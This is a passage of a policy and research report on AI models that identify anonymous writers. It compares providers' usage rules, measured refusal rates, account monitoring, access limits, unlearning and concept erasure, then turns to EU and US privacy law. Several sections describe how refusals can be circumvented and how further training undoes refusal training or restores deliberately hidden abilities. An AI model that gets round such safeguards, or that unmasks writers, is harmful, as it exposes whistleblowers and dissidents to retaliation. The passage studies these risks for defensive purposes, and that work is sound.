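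Rewriting new text also leaves the writer's earlier posts unchanged. Even if the writer deletes them, an attacker may have archived copies to compare with a disguised text. If the doctor starts rewriting his comments but keeps the same username, a reader can scroll back to his earlier comment about the late clinic.

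## What model providers can do

Writers can disguise only their own new text, but a company that provides a language model can affect every request for an author's name, including requests about comments posted years ago. The table lists the company's main options, from the shallowest to the deepest, and whom each one stops. An API customer sends requests to the model from a program, often thousands at a time.

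| Option | Casual chat user | Bulk API customer | Someone with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Deter some | Deter businesses with an account to lose | Almost no effect |
| Training the model to refuse | Stops many | Stops few at present | Further training can undo it |
| Monitoring accounts | Misses most single requests | Works best here | No effect |
| Limits on access | Stop some | Could stop most | No effect after release |
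| Removing the ability | Would stop them | Would stop them | Would delay them until further training restored it |

### Usage rules

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Because the rule depends on the customer's purpose, an author who asks only out of curiosity which colleague rejected his paper has arguably not broken it, though he could still retaliate once he has the name.

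Another of Anthropic's rules covers guessing someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, but only from biometric data such as faces. Guessing these from writing would have to fall under a more general rule, such as the one against tracking people's online activities without their consent. As of December 2025, Anthropic's support page *Using agents according to our usage policy* went further and told customers not to use agents to profile people by protected or sensitive characteristics.

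OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are stricter about attributes and vaguer about names.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an anonymous writer | Forbidden if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | No specific rule, but a general ban on profiling people or aggregating their private information without authorization |
| Inferring sensitive attributes from text | No specific rule | Forbidden whatever the purpose |
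| Impersonating a real person to mislead others | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Exceptions | Include journalism, content moderation, and analysis that people have agreed to | Case by case, for approved partners |

OpenAI's policy doesn't define "sensitive attributes". If sex is one, the rule also forbids fairness audits that rely on guessing users' sex, unless OpenAI grants an exception. The policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing", which could discourage outside researchers from measuring how often a model identifies anonymous authors.

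One of Anthropic's rules could help people who are falsely accused of writing something. If an employer uses Claude to recommend disciplining or dismissing a worker, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the employer must tell the worker that AI was involved. A worker who lost her job because Claude wrongly attributed a hostile review to her would then at least know what to dispute.

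Rules like these mostly influence people who need continued access to the model. A recruitment firm that depends on a model for its business has a reason to obey them, but a stalker can make one request and abandon the account.

### Refusals

A provider can also train the model to decline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which described how the company wanted its models to behave, told them not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. But it made an exception for analysing or reformatting text the user had supplied. For example, a model could turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, because the user already had them.

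That reasoning doesn't work for authorship. Someone who pastes in an anonymous comment doesn't have the writer's name, so the model would be adding the only part that is secret. The exception limited the model to material from the user's input, which suggests that it doesn't cover a name from the model's memory. However, the examples for the privacy rule concerned contact details and similar personal data, not authorship.

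OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar overall.

Models hardly ever refuse to name an author through an API. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused more often than the models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but still for under 2% of texts.

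Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, compared with 14 (1%) through the API. To find out why, the researchers ran 500 Reddit comments and 500 published journal reviews through both, using a one-line question and the longer prompt from their main tests.

| Texts | Prompt | Declined, Claude Code | Declined, API | Correctly named, Claude Code | Correctly named, API |
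|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Short | 443 | 77 | 22 | 157 |
| Reddit comments | Long | 199 | 16 | 145 | 181 |
| Journal reviews | Short | 205 | 22 | 47 | 128 |
| Journal reviews | Long | 268 | 14 | 97 | 134 |

Both samples included extra texts by writers the model knew well, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the absolute numbers.

For this test, the researchers replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own, turned off its tools and removed the account holder's email address, so none of these can explain the gap. Separate safety filters can't explain it either, because they blocked at most 16 texts in any condition. The model itself wrote nearly all the refusals. Claude Code may have added other text around the request that made the model more cautious, but the cause is unknown.

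Whatever the cause, a refusal rate measured in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another product that uses the same model. The product with fewer refusals here is also more convenient for someone who wants to identify who wrote thousands of texts.

The number of refusals is also a poor guide to how many people they protect. With the long prompt, Fable 5.2 declined to answer for 183 more Reddit comments in Claude Code than through the API, but it correctly named only 36 fewer users. Most of the answers prevented were wrong names, which helps people who might be falsely accused but does less for those the model can recognise. With the short question, the refusals prevented about as many right names as wrong ones.

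When Fable 5.2 refused to name a writer, it usually gave the risk of naming the wrong person as its reason. With the short question in Claude Code, it did so in 422 of 443 refusals on Reddit comments and mentioned privacy in only six. It mentioned the writer's anonymity more often for journal reviews. If the risk of a mistake is the real reason, refusals could become rarer as models become more accurate, even though people would then need them more. Training a model to refuse in order to protect the writer's privacy would avoid this problem.

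People can get around refusals, so they are better at stopping casual users than determined ones.

### The cost of refusing

Desai and colleagues, who told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, suggest that developers could make models refuse more often. The simplest rule would be to refuse every request to name an author, but that would also block a reader asking who wrote a poem, a historian investigating a disputed letter, and a moderator checking whether a banned user has returned.

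If 100 of every 10,000 requests for an author's name are hostile, a model that refuses 90% of these and 5% of the rest stops 90 hostile requests and refuses 495 legitimate ones, or 5.5 for each hostile request it stops. That is a good trade if the legitimate users mostly want to identify a poem, which they can do with a search engine, but a worse one if many of them are moderators dealing with harassment.

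The hardest legitimate request to accommodate comes from a whistleblower who wants to know whether a model would identify her from her draft. Her request looks exactly like one from an employer who has obtained the draft, and the employer could also claim to have written it. The 2025 version of the Model Spec raised the same problem with political persuasion. If a model would tailor its arguments to users who described themselves, anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

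A rule based on the author may work better than one based on the request, because a historian with two candidates for a letter and a manager with a list of staff would ask almost the same question. A model could say who wrote published, signed work and refuse to name living people who wrote anonymously or under a pseudonym. It would still make mistakes, because it can't always tell whether an unfamiliar text was signed.

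### Monitoring accounts

Providers can look for misuse across many requests. Under its usage policy, Anthropic monitors use of its models and may warn customers, slow their access or close their accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. This figure covers every kind of violation, so it isn't evidence that the company catches people who unmask anonymous writers.

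Monitoring should work best against customers who submit texts in bulk. An account that sends 15,000 reviews with the same instructions is easy to notice, and the provider can suspend it before it finishes. A stalker may need only one answer, and would still have the name after the provider closed the account.

Some API customers resell access to their own users, so thousands of people may appear to the provider as one large account. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. This at least lets OpenAI require those companies to do their own monitoring.

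Monitoring also conflicts with users' privacy. When Desai and colleagues tested DeepSeek's model, they used only hosts that promised not to keep any data. This protected the texts, but a host that keeps no data has no records to search if someone later reports misuse. Both a whistleblower who wants a model to disguise her writing and a person trying to identify her have good reason to choose such a host.

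### Limits on access

Some abilities are too useful to remove but too risky to offer to everyone. Anthropic already lets customers apply for looser safeguards on cybersecurity and the life sciences. Under a similar programme, the model would refuse to infer authorship by default, but approved historians, moderators and forensic linguists could use the ability for a stated purpose.

A provider could also limit how many authorship requests an account can make. At 100 a day, one account would need about five months to get through the 15,136 conference reviews that Desai and colleagues tested. The limit would not protect a person someone has already singled out.

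Some attribution methods need the probabilities a model gives to each word, and methods that learn from few labeled examples may need a fine-tuning service. A provider could also restrict these features, or reject fine-tuning data that pairs people's writing with their health or sexuality.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic uses a company called Persona to process identity documents and biometric data. The privacy policy took effect in July 2026 for consumer accounts but not for the developer platform or enterprise customers, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. It therefore applies to casual chat users but not to bulk customers.

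These checks create their own privacy risk. The Next Web also reports that a security incident exposed about 2,500 Persona files, and that the chat platform Discord dropped the company after users objected. People who write anonymously for their safety may be especially unwilling to show a passport before using a tool that could help disguise their writing.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that a customer is harmless. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can approve law-enforcement and intelligence uses, subject to principles that include a ban on mass domestic surveillance. Governments are among the attackers that dissidents fear most, so dissidents' safety depends heavily on how well the companies judge these cases and whether they can check how approved customers use the models.

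### Removing the ability

All these safeguards leave the model able to recognise authors. A developer could instead try to prevent the model from learning this ability, for example by deleting bylines and usernames from the training data. The model might still learn how an island doctor writes about ferries, but it would have fewer chances to connect that writing to his name. It would also learn less about who wrote which novel or scientific paper, unless the developer kept the names on those works.

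Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training. In a simple version, the developer adjusts the model's weights θ to achieve

$$\min_\theta\;\big[L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-\lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's loss when it names authors from their writing, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is its loss on everything else. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at naming authors, and λ sets how much worse the developer will let it get at everything else.

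A person could ask a company to remove what its model has learned about them, but the company would need to know which texts that person wrote. Someone with a secret pseudonym would therefore have to tell the company about the link they want to hide.

Unlearning may also hide an ability without removing it. A little fine-tuning restored the abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden on purpose, so the developer should check whether fine-tuning brings the ability back before claiming to have removed it.

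Concept erasure edits the model's activations while it runs. Let *x* be the activations at one layer, and let *z* be the attribute to hide, such as 1 for women and 0 for men. Linear erasure looks for the smallest edit *r* that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the attribute:

$$\min_r\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(x)-x\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}\big(r(x),z\big)=0$$

With two groups, the condition means that the edited activations have the same average for women as for men. A linear probe's average score is therefore the same for both groups, so a logistic probe can't achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations and always predicts the overall share of women.

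This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one activation is always 0 for women, and is +2 or −2 equally often for men. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe finds nothing, but squaring the activation separates them perfectly. Language models aren't linear, so later layers could recover the attribute in a similar way.

Linear erasure is also better suited to hiding a few broad categories than to hiding an author's identity. Hiding an attribute with two values removes one direction from the activations, and hiding one with *k* values can remove up to *k* − 1. The Llama 2 model in which Chen and colleagues trained their probes has 5,120 activations at each layer. Hiding which of 3,342 conference reviewers wrote a text could remove up to 3,341 directions, or about two-thirds of the layer's 5,120. Removing that many could destroy a lot of other information, though the real number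 might be much smaller if reviewers differ in only a few main ways.

Even a small edit can do damage, because models use information about authors for ordinary tasks:

- **Translation.** "I'm tired" becomes "je suis fatigué" in French if a man wrote it and "je suis fatiguée" if a woman did. A model that can't represent the writer's sex would have to guess or ask.
- **Tone.** A nurse and a frightened teenager who ask about the same overdose need different answers.
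- **Safety for minors.** OpenAI says that it builds age-appropriate safeguards for teenagers. A service can only apply these if it knows or can guess who is a teenager. Without the guess, it has to trust what users say or ask for documents.

Information about the author also helps a model predict words such as the island doctor's "daft", so removing all of it would make the model's predictions worse. The model would probably also be worse at helping people write in their own style.

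A narrower aim seems more realistic. A developer could try to weaken the model's association between writing and the names of private individuals, while leaving it able to recognise a dialect or a child's writing. This would not protect against attribute inference, but it would do less harm to translation and the safety of minors.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't watch how people use them, close anyone's account or withdraw the copies. An edit that runs alongside the model is code that users can leave out. Refusals and unlearning are part of the weights, but anyone with the computing power to train the model further can try to undo them. Keeping names out of the training data is probably the hardest of these measures to reverse, because an attacker would need to collect the missing data.

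Downloadable models can already infer attributes such as a writer's sex, though the one tested on naming authors recognised few people. If a future downloadable model recognised authors as well as Fable 5.2 does, releasing it would permanently give everyone that ability, so its developer would need to test for this ability before release.

### Testing before release

Providers that test only a model's default behavior could think it much safer than it is. With the short question in Claude Code, Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 22 of the 500 Reddit comments, or 4%. With the long prompt through the API, it did so for 181 of the same comments, or 36%.

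A better test would try to bring the ability out in several ways:

1. Ask a clear, properly formatted question through every route that customers will have, including at the highest reasoning effort. Even a stray space in the prompt may lower the score.
2. For attributes with a few possible answers, such as sex or age group, try bootstrapping from the model's own answers, to show what someone without labels could achieve.
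3. Fine-tune the model on increasing numbers of labelled writers, with a simple text classifier for comparison, to learn how much a small labelled set adds.
4. Repeat the tests on a version without refusal training, to learn what remains if somebody removes the refusals.

The texts should be private or newer than the model. *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with different genres and text lengths, could help show whether the results hold outside English. It found that authorship models still work substantially better in some languages than in others. But it draws partly on public web pages and existing datasets, so a model may have seen some of its texts with the authors' names attached.

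Testers also need to distinguish refusals from other failures to name someone. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, about half of the replies that named nobody for a journal review said that AI had written the review or helped to write it. A detector also flagged AI use in 93% of those cases. Counting these replies as refusals would make the model seem more protective than it is.

Running 1,000 texts through two routes with two prompts each would cost about $120, at about three cents per answer. The fine-tuning tests would cost more, but they could reveal a risk that the chatbot's answers don't. If fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled writers made a model much better at inferring illness, the company would have good reason to restrict its fine-tuning service, even if the chatbot always refused to guess.

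## Rules for data holders, institutions and governments

A model provider can't stop someone from using a downloaded model to infer who wrote a text, but that person still needs the text. Whoever holds it can decide whether to release it and in what form, and the law can limit what people do with it afterwards.

Suppose a company asks its 400 employees for anonymous comments. An outside firm collects them, removes the names and gives each manager the comments from his own team. One manager reads a comment saying that he takes credit for other people's work. He pastes it into a language model, along with old emails from the 12 members of his team, and asks which of them wrote it.

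### Publishing interviews and chat logs

Earlier researchers found that generally the only effective protection for "anonymised" tables of data was not to release them. Lermen and colleagues, who re-identified some of the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews, think free text needs similar caution. Data holders also cannot recall a file after publishing it. AOL withdrew its search logs within days of releasing them in 2006, but Ko and colleagues could still run an AI agent on them twenty years later.

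An organisation that still wants to publish its data can first test whether an agent can identify the participants. It usually knows who they are, so unlike outsiders, it can check every name the agent proposes. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, testing 1,250 interviews would cost at most $5,000.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sets a demanding standard for passing such a test. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft it opened for consultation in July, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If an agent can name 40 people out of 1,250, the publisher has to treat the whole collection as personal data or separate those 40 from the rest. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment as technology improves. That works for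 data in a locked system, but a publisher can't take back a public file if a later assessment finds that people in it can be identified.

Chat logs also contain information about people other than the user. If a user asks about her brother's drinking, removing her name does not protect him. The same problem arises with search data, which the European Commission wants Google to anonymise and share with rival search engines. Anu Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, pointed out that this anonymisation concerns only the person who typed the search, and that data-protection law still applies to anyone else in the data.

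A data holder can let approved researchers work with the data inside a system that prevents copying, instead of publishing it. The holder can then see what researchers do and end their access. A confidentiality agreement alone is much weaker, because researchers can break it on their own computers without anyone noticing. The EDPB's guidelines on scientific research include both secure environments and confidentiality agreements among their safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

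Forum posts are already public, so a platform can only make them slower to collect. Limiting how many pages a visitor can load would hinder a search through 89,000 accounts, but it would not hinder a stalker who reads the posts from a single account.

The EDPB has also drafted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), for private organisations that collect web pages to train models. Its suggestions include skipping sites that clearly oppose scraping and pseudonymising the data collected from other sites. Replacing usernames could make it harder for a model to name authors. But the guidelines don't address someone who scrapes a forum to unmask its members, and following them won't remove the copies that companies have already made.

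### Staff surveys, peer review and whistleblowing

Institutions that promise anonymity often remove the writer's name but pass on the original wording. The people who read it also tend to have a short list of people who could have written it, which makes identifying the writer much easier than if it could be anyone.

Suppose the style and content of the survey comment make it 20 times as likely to come from one particular employee as from any other. If the manager knows that it came from his team of 12, the probability that she wrote it is 20/(20 + 11), or about 65%. If it could have come from any of the 400 staff, the probability is 20/(20 + 399), or about 5%. So the company could protect her considerably by mixing comments from all its teams, unless the comment mentions something only her team would know.

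Reporting only scores and dropping the comments removes the writing style, but doesn't always hide what each person thinks. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a manager who sees only how many team members chose each answer from 1 to 5. If everyone took part and nobody answered above 3, he knows that every member of the team is critical. A minimum team size wouldn't prevent this, because everyone in a team of any size could answer that way.

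Alternatively, someone outside the management could summarise the comments. A summary such as "Several people feel that credit goes to the wrong person" conveys the complaint without the original wording. Summarising loses detail, which is a bigger problem in peer review, because authors need a reviewer's exact technical objections to fix their paper. A conference can instead keep the reviews as written and stop publishing its list of reviewers, since a model names reviewers more accurately when it has the list.

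The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids disclosing a whistleblower's identity, without their consent, to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle the report. The same rule covers any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the identity. When a model can deduce the author from the wording, the rule arguably covers the wording too, and the staff should pass on the facts in their own words. A summary doesn't help a whistleblower if only three people knew the facts, because the facts alone can give them away.

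### When a pseudonymous text is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It therefore protects the author of an unsigned comment only if the comment relates to her and someone could identify her.

The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*. After the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the people who wrote them. The EU's highest court ruled on three points, as it explained in *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025):

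- A personal opinion relates to its author. Nobody has to examine its content, purpose or effect to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone. They may be personal for the SRB, which can identify the authors, and not for a recipient that can't.
- The duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time it collects them. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

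The case arose under the separate data-protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts's *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions. The survey comment is an opinion, so it relates to the employee who wrote it. It might be anonymous to an outside firm of statisticians but personal data for a manager who has years of her emails.

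The test is whether someone could identify the writer by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB interprets this strictly in its draft. It cautions against assuming that people lack a motive, so a company can't argue that its managers don't care who wrote what. It doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, and it discounts even a legal ban if good evidence shows that people ignore it. It also expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identification.

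Accuracy and reliable confidence scores also matter legally. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody tries to infer the salaries of a company's staff but succeeds for only one employee and can't tell which one. The EDPB doesn't consider this effective enough to count. A model that named one author in thirty would presumably count if its confidence scores reliably identified the correct answer, even with the same overall accuracy.

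In November 2025, the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for every holder merely because someone else could identify the person it relates to. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this change, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

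In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation, as Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and negotiations on a final text cannot start until it does. The existing definition remains the law for now.

### When a guess is sensitive data

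The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, politics, religion, trade-union membership, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. This prohibition does not cover age, sex or income, so guesses about them get only the protection that applies to all personal data.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a trait such as sexual orientation only indirectly. Lithuania required certain officials to declare their private interests and published parts of the declarations online. A declaration that named a spouse or partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data.

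In a 2023 case about Meta, the court went further and held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. An employer who wrongly concluded from a worker's comments that she was ill could therefore break the rule.

Taken literally, these rulings could make almost any long text sensitive, because a model may be able to infer the author's politics from it. A forum would then need explicit consent even to host posts about football. The court has not had to decide whether the rule extends that far. The rule is easier to apply to someone who makes the inference than to everyone who holds a text that would allow it.

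The EU's AI Act adds less than its wording might suggest. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, and writing is a kind of behaviour.

However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work treat typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the written text. The ban on inferring the listed traits from biometric data uses the same definition, so it probably doesn't cover writing style. Even if it did, it wouldn't help the author of the survey comment, because the manager wants her name, not one of those traits.

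The Act's rules for high-risk systems might apply to a tool that an employer uses to monitor or evaluate workers. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to change when those rules take effect, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so people's rights over inferences about them depend on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences, even those drawn from public information. A Californian could therefore find out what a data broker had inferred from her forum posts. The right to delete is narrower, because it covers only information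 that the business collected from her.

The California law has protected employees as well as customers since 2023, though only at businesses above a certain size. Information counts as "deidentified" only if the business can't reasonably use it to infer things about a particular person and publicly commits not to re-identify anyone. A company that asked a model who wrote a survey comment would break that commitment.

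Since January 2026, California's regulations have also required a business to conduct a risk assessment when it uses automated processing to infer things like health or reliability from systematic observation of its workers. The requirement would probably apply to a program that read every message, but might not apply to a manager who asked a language model a single question.

Colorado's privacy rules generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences", such as a conclusion about someone's health or religion. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a business infers from non-health data. Both laws fit the case of a shop that guesses a customer is pregnant, but neither protects people as employees, so they wouldn't apply to the survey.

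### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people hand over much better than the conclusions organisations draw from them. They proposed a new right against "high-risk" inferences, which are invasive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used for important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain:

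1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The reliability requirement would help people whom a model wrongly accuses, but not a whistleblower whom it correctly names. It might even encourage employers to buy a more accurate tool. The other two requirements would have to protect the whistleblower. Using old work emails to track down a critic is hardly acceptable, however well the method works.

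Critics can reasonably ask how much the right would add. The GDPR already requires a legal basis, fairness and accuracy, and *EDPS v SRB* has made it clearer that opinions relate to their authors. If regulators don't enforce those duties, they may not enforce a new one. Companies would also object to revealing their methods, which they regard as trade secrets.

Freedom of expression is a more serious difficulty. Historians and journalists often draw damaging conclusions about people from their writing, and requiring them to justify each one in advance would obstruct legitimate work. In the United States, a law against drawing conclusions from public text would also face a First Amendment challenge. Limiting the right to consequential decisions by organisations would avoid much of this difficulty, but the right would then not protect people from most stalkers.

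### Regulating data, inferences or uses

Regulating data means controlling who gets the text. This is the easiest approach to check, because an inspector can look at the file. But ordinary writing reveals so much about its author that strict rules for every text would restrict much harmless activity.

Regulating inferences targets the step that exposes the author, but that step may be a single question in a chat window, which is hard to detect. Ogbogu instead proposes auditing what models are able to infer, with independently reviewed public impact assessments. An audit doesn't depend on detecting individual inferences. However, it would probably find that most capable models can infer sensitive traits, and regulators would still have to decide what to do about that.

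Rules about uses forbid acting on a guess but not making it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, online platforms may not show people adverts based on profiling with sensitive data. The EDPB confirms in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that the ban applies even when the platform has a valid legal basis for processing the data. Regulators can look for prohibited adverts, and a worker knows when she has been dismissed, but it is hard to prove that a guess was the reason. Such rules also come too late for people who are endangered by exposure itself.

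The table applies the main measures to the manager who wants to know who criticised him.

| Measure | Does it apply to the survey? | Who could detect a breach? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the wording or mixing teams | Yes, if the company chooses it | Staff who see what managers receive | Strong in principle, since the manager either has no wording to paste in or can't tell which comments came from his team |
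| A contract or policy against identifying authors | Yes | The company, if it checks the manager's computer | Weak without technical limits |
| GDPR | Yes, if he could identify the author | Staff through access requests, or a regulator | Fines for false claims of anonymity, but not for a case like this |
| AI Act's biometric ban | Probably not | Nobody, as there is no breach | None for writing style |
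| California's privacy law | Yes, if the business is large enough | Staff who ask to see inferences, or the state | Untested on authorship |
| Right to reasonable inferences | It would, but it isn't law | Staff, if the company had to notify them | None |
| Ban on retaliation | Only for protected reports or activity | The worker, if she suspects the reason | Depends on proving why the manager acted |

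The company may have broken the GDPR even before the manager's search, by promising anonymity. The EDPB's draft tells organisations not to describe data as anonymous when people are still identifiable, and the author of a comment from a team of 12 may well be. The search would be a separate breach unless the company could show a legal basis for it, which seems unlikely after it had promised anonymity. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity wouldn't cover a manager acting at work.

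Regulators punish false claims of anonymity. Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymous data (Hennis, 2026, *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*). Investigators could examine the company's dataset in that case, but if a manager asks a chatbot on their own phone who wrote a text, the company might have no record of the question.

The employee's best chance of finding out is to ask the company for all the data it holds about her. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. It also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's Omnibus proposal would weaken workers' data-protection rights. Even under the present rules, a request will reveal the manager's conclusion only if he wrote it down and the company hands it over.
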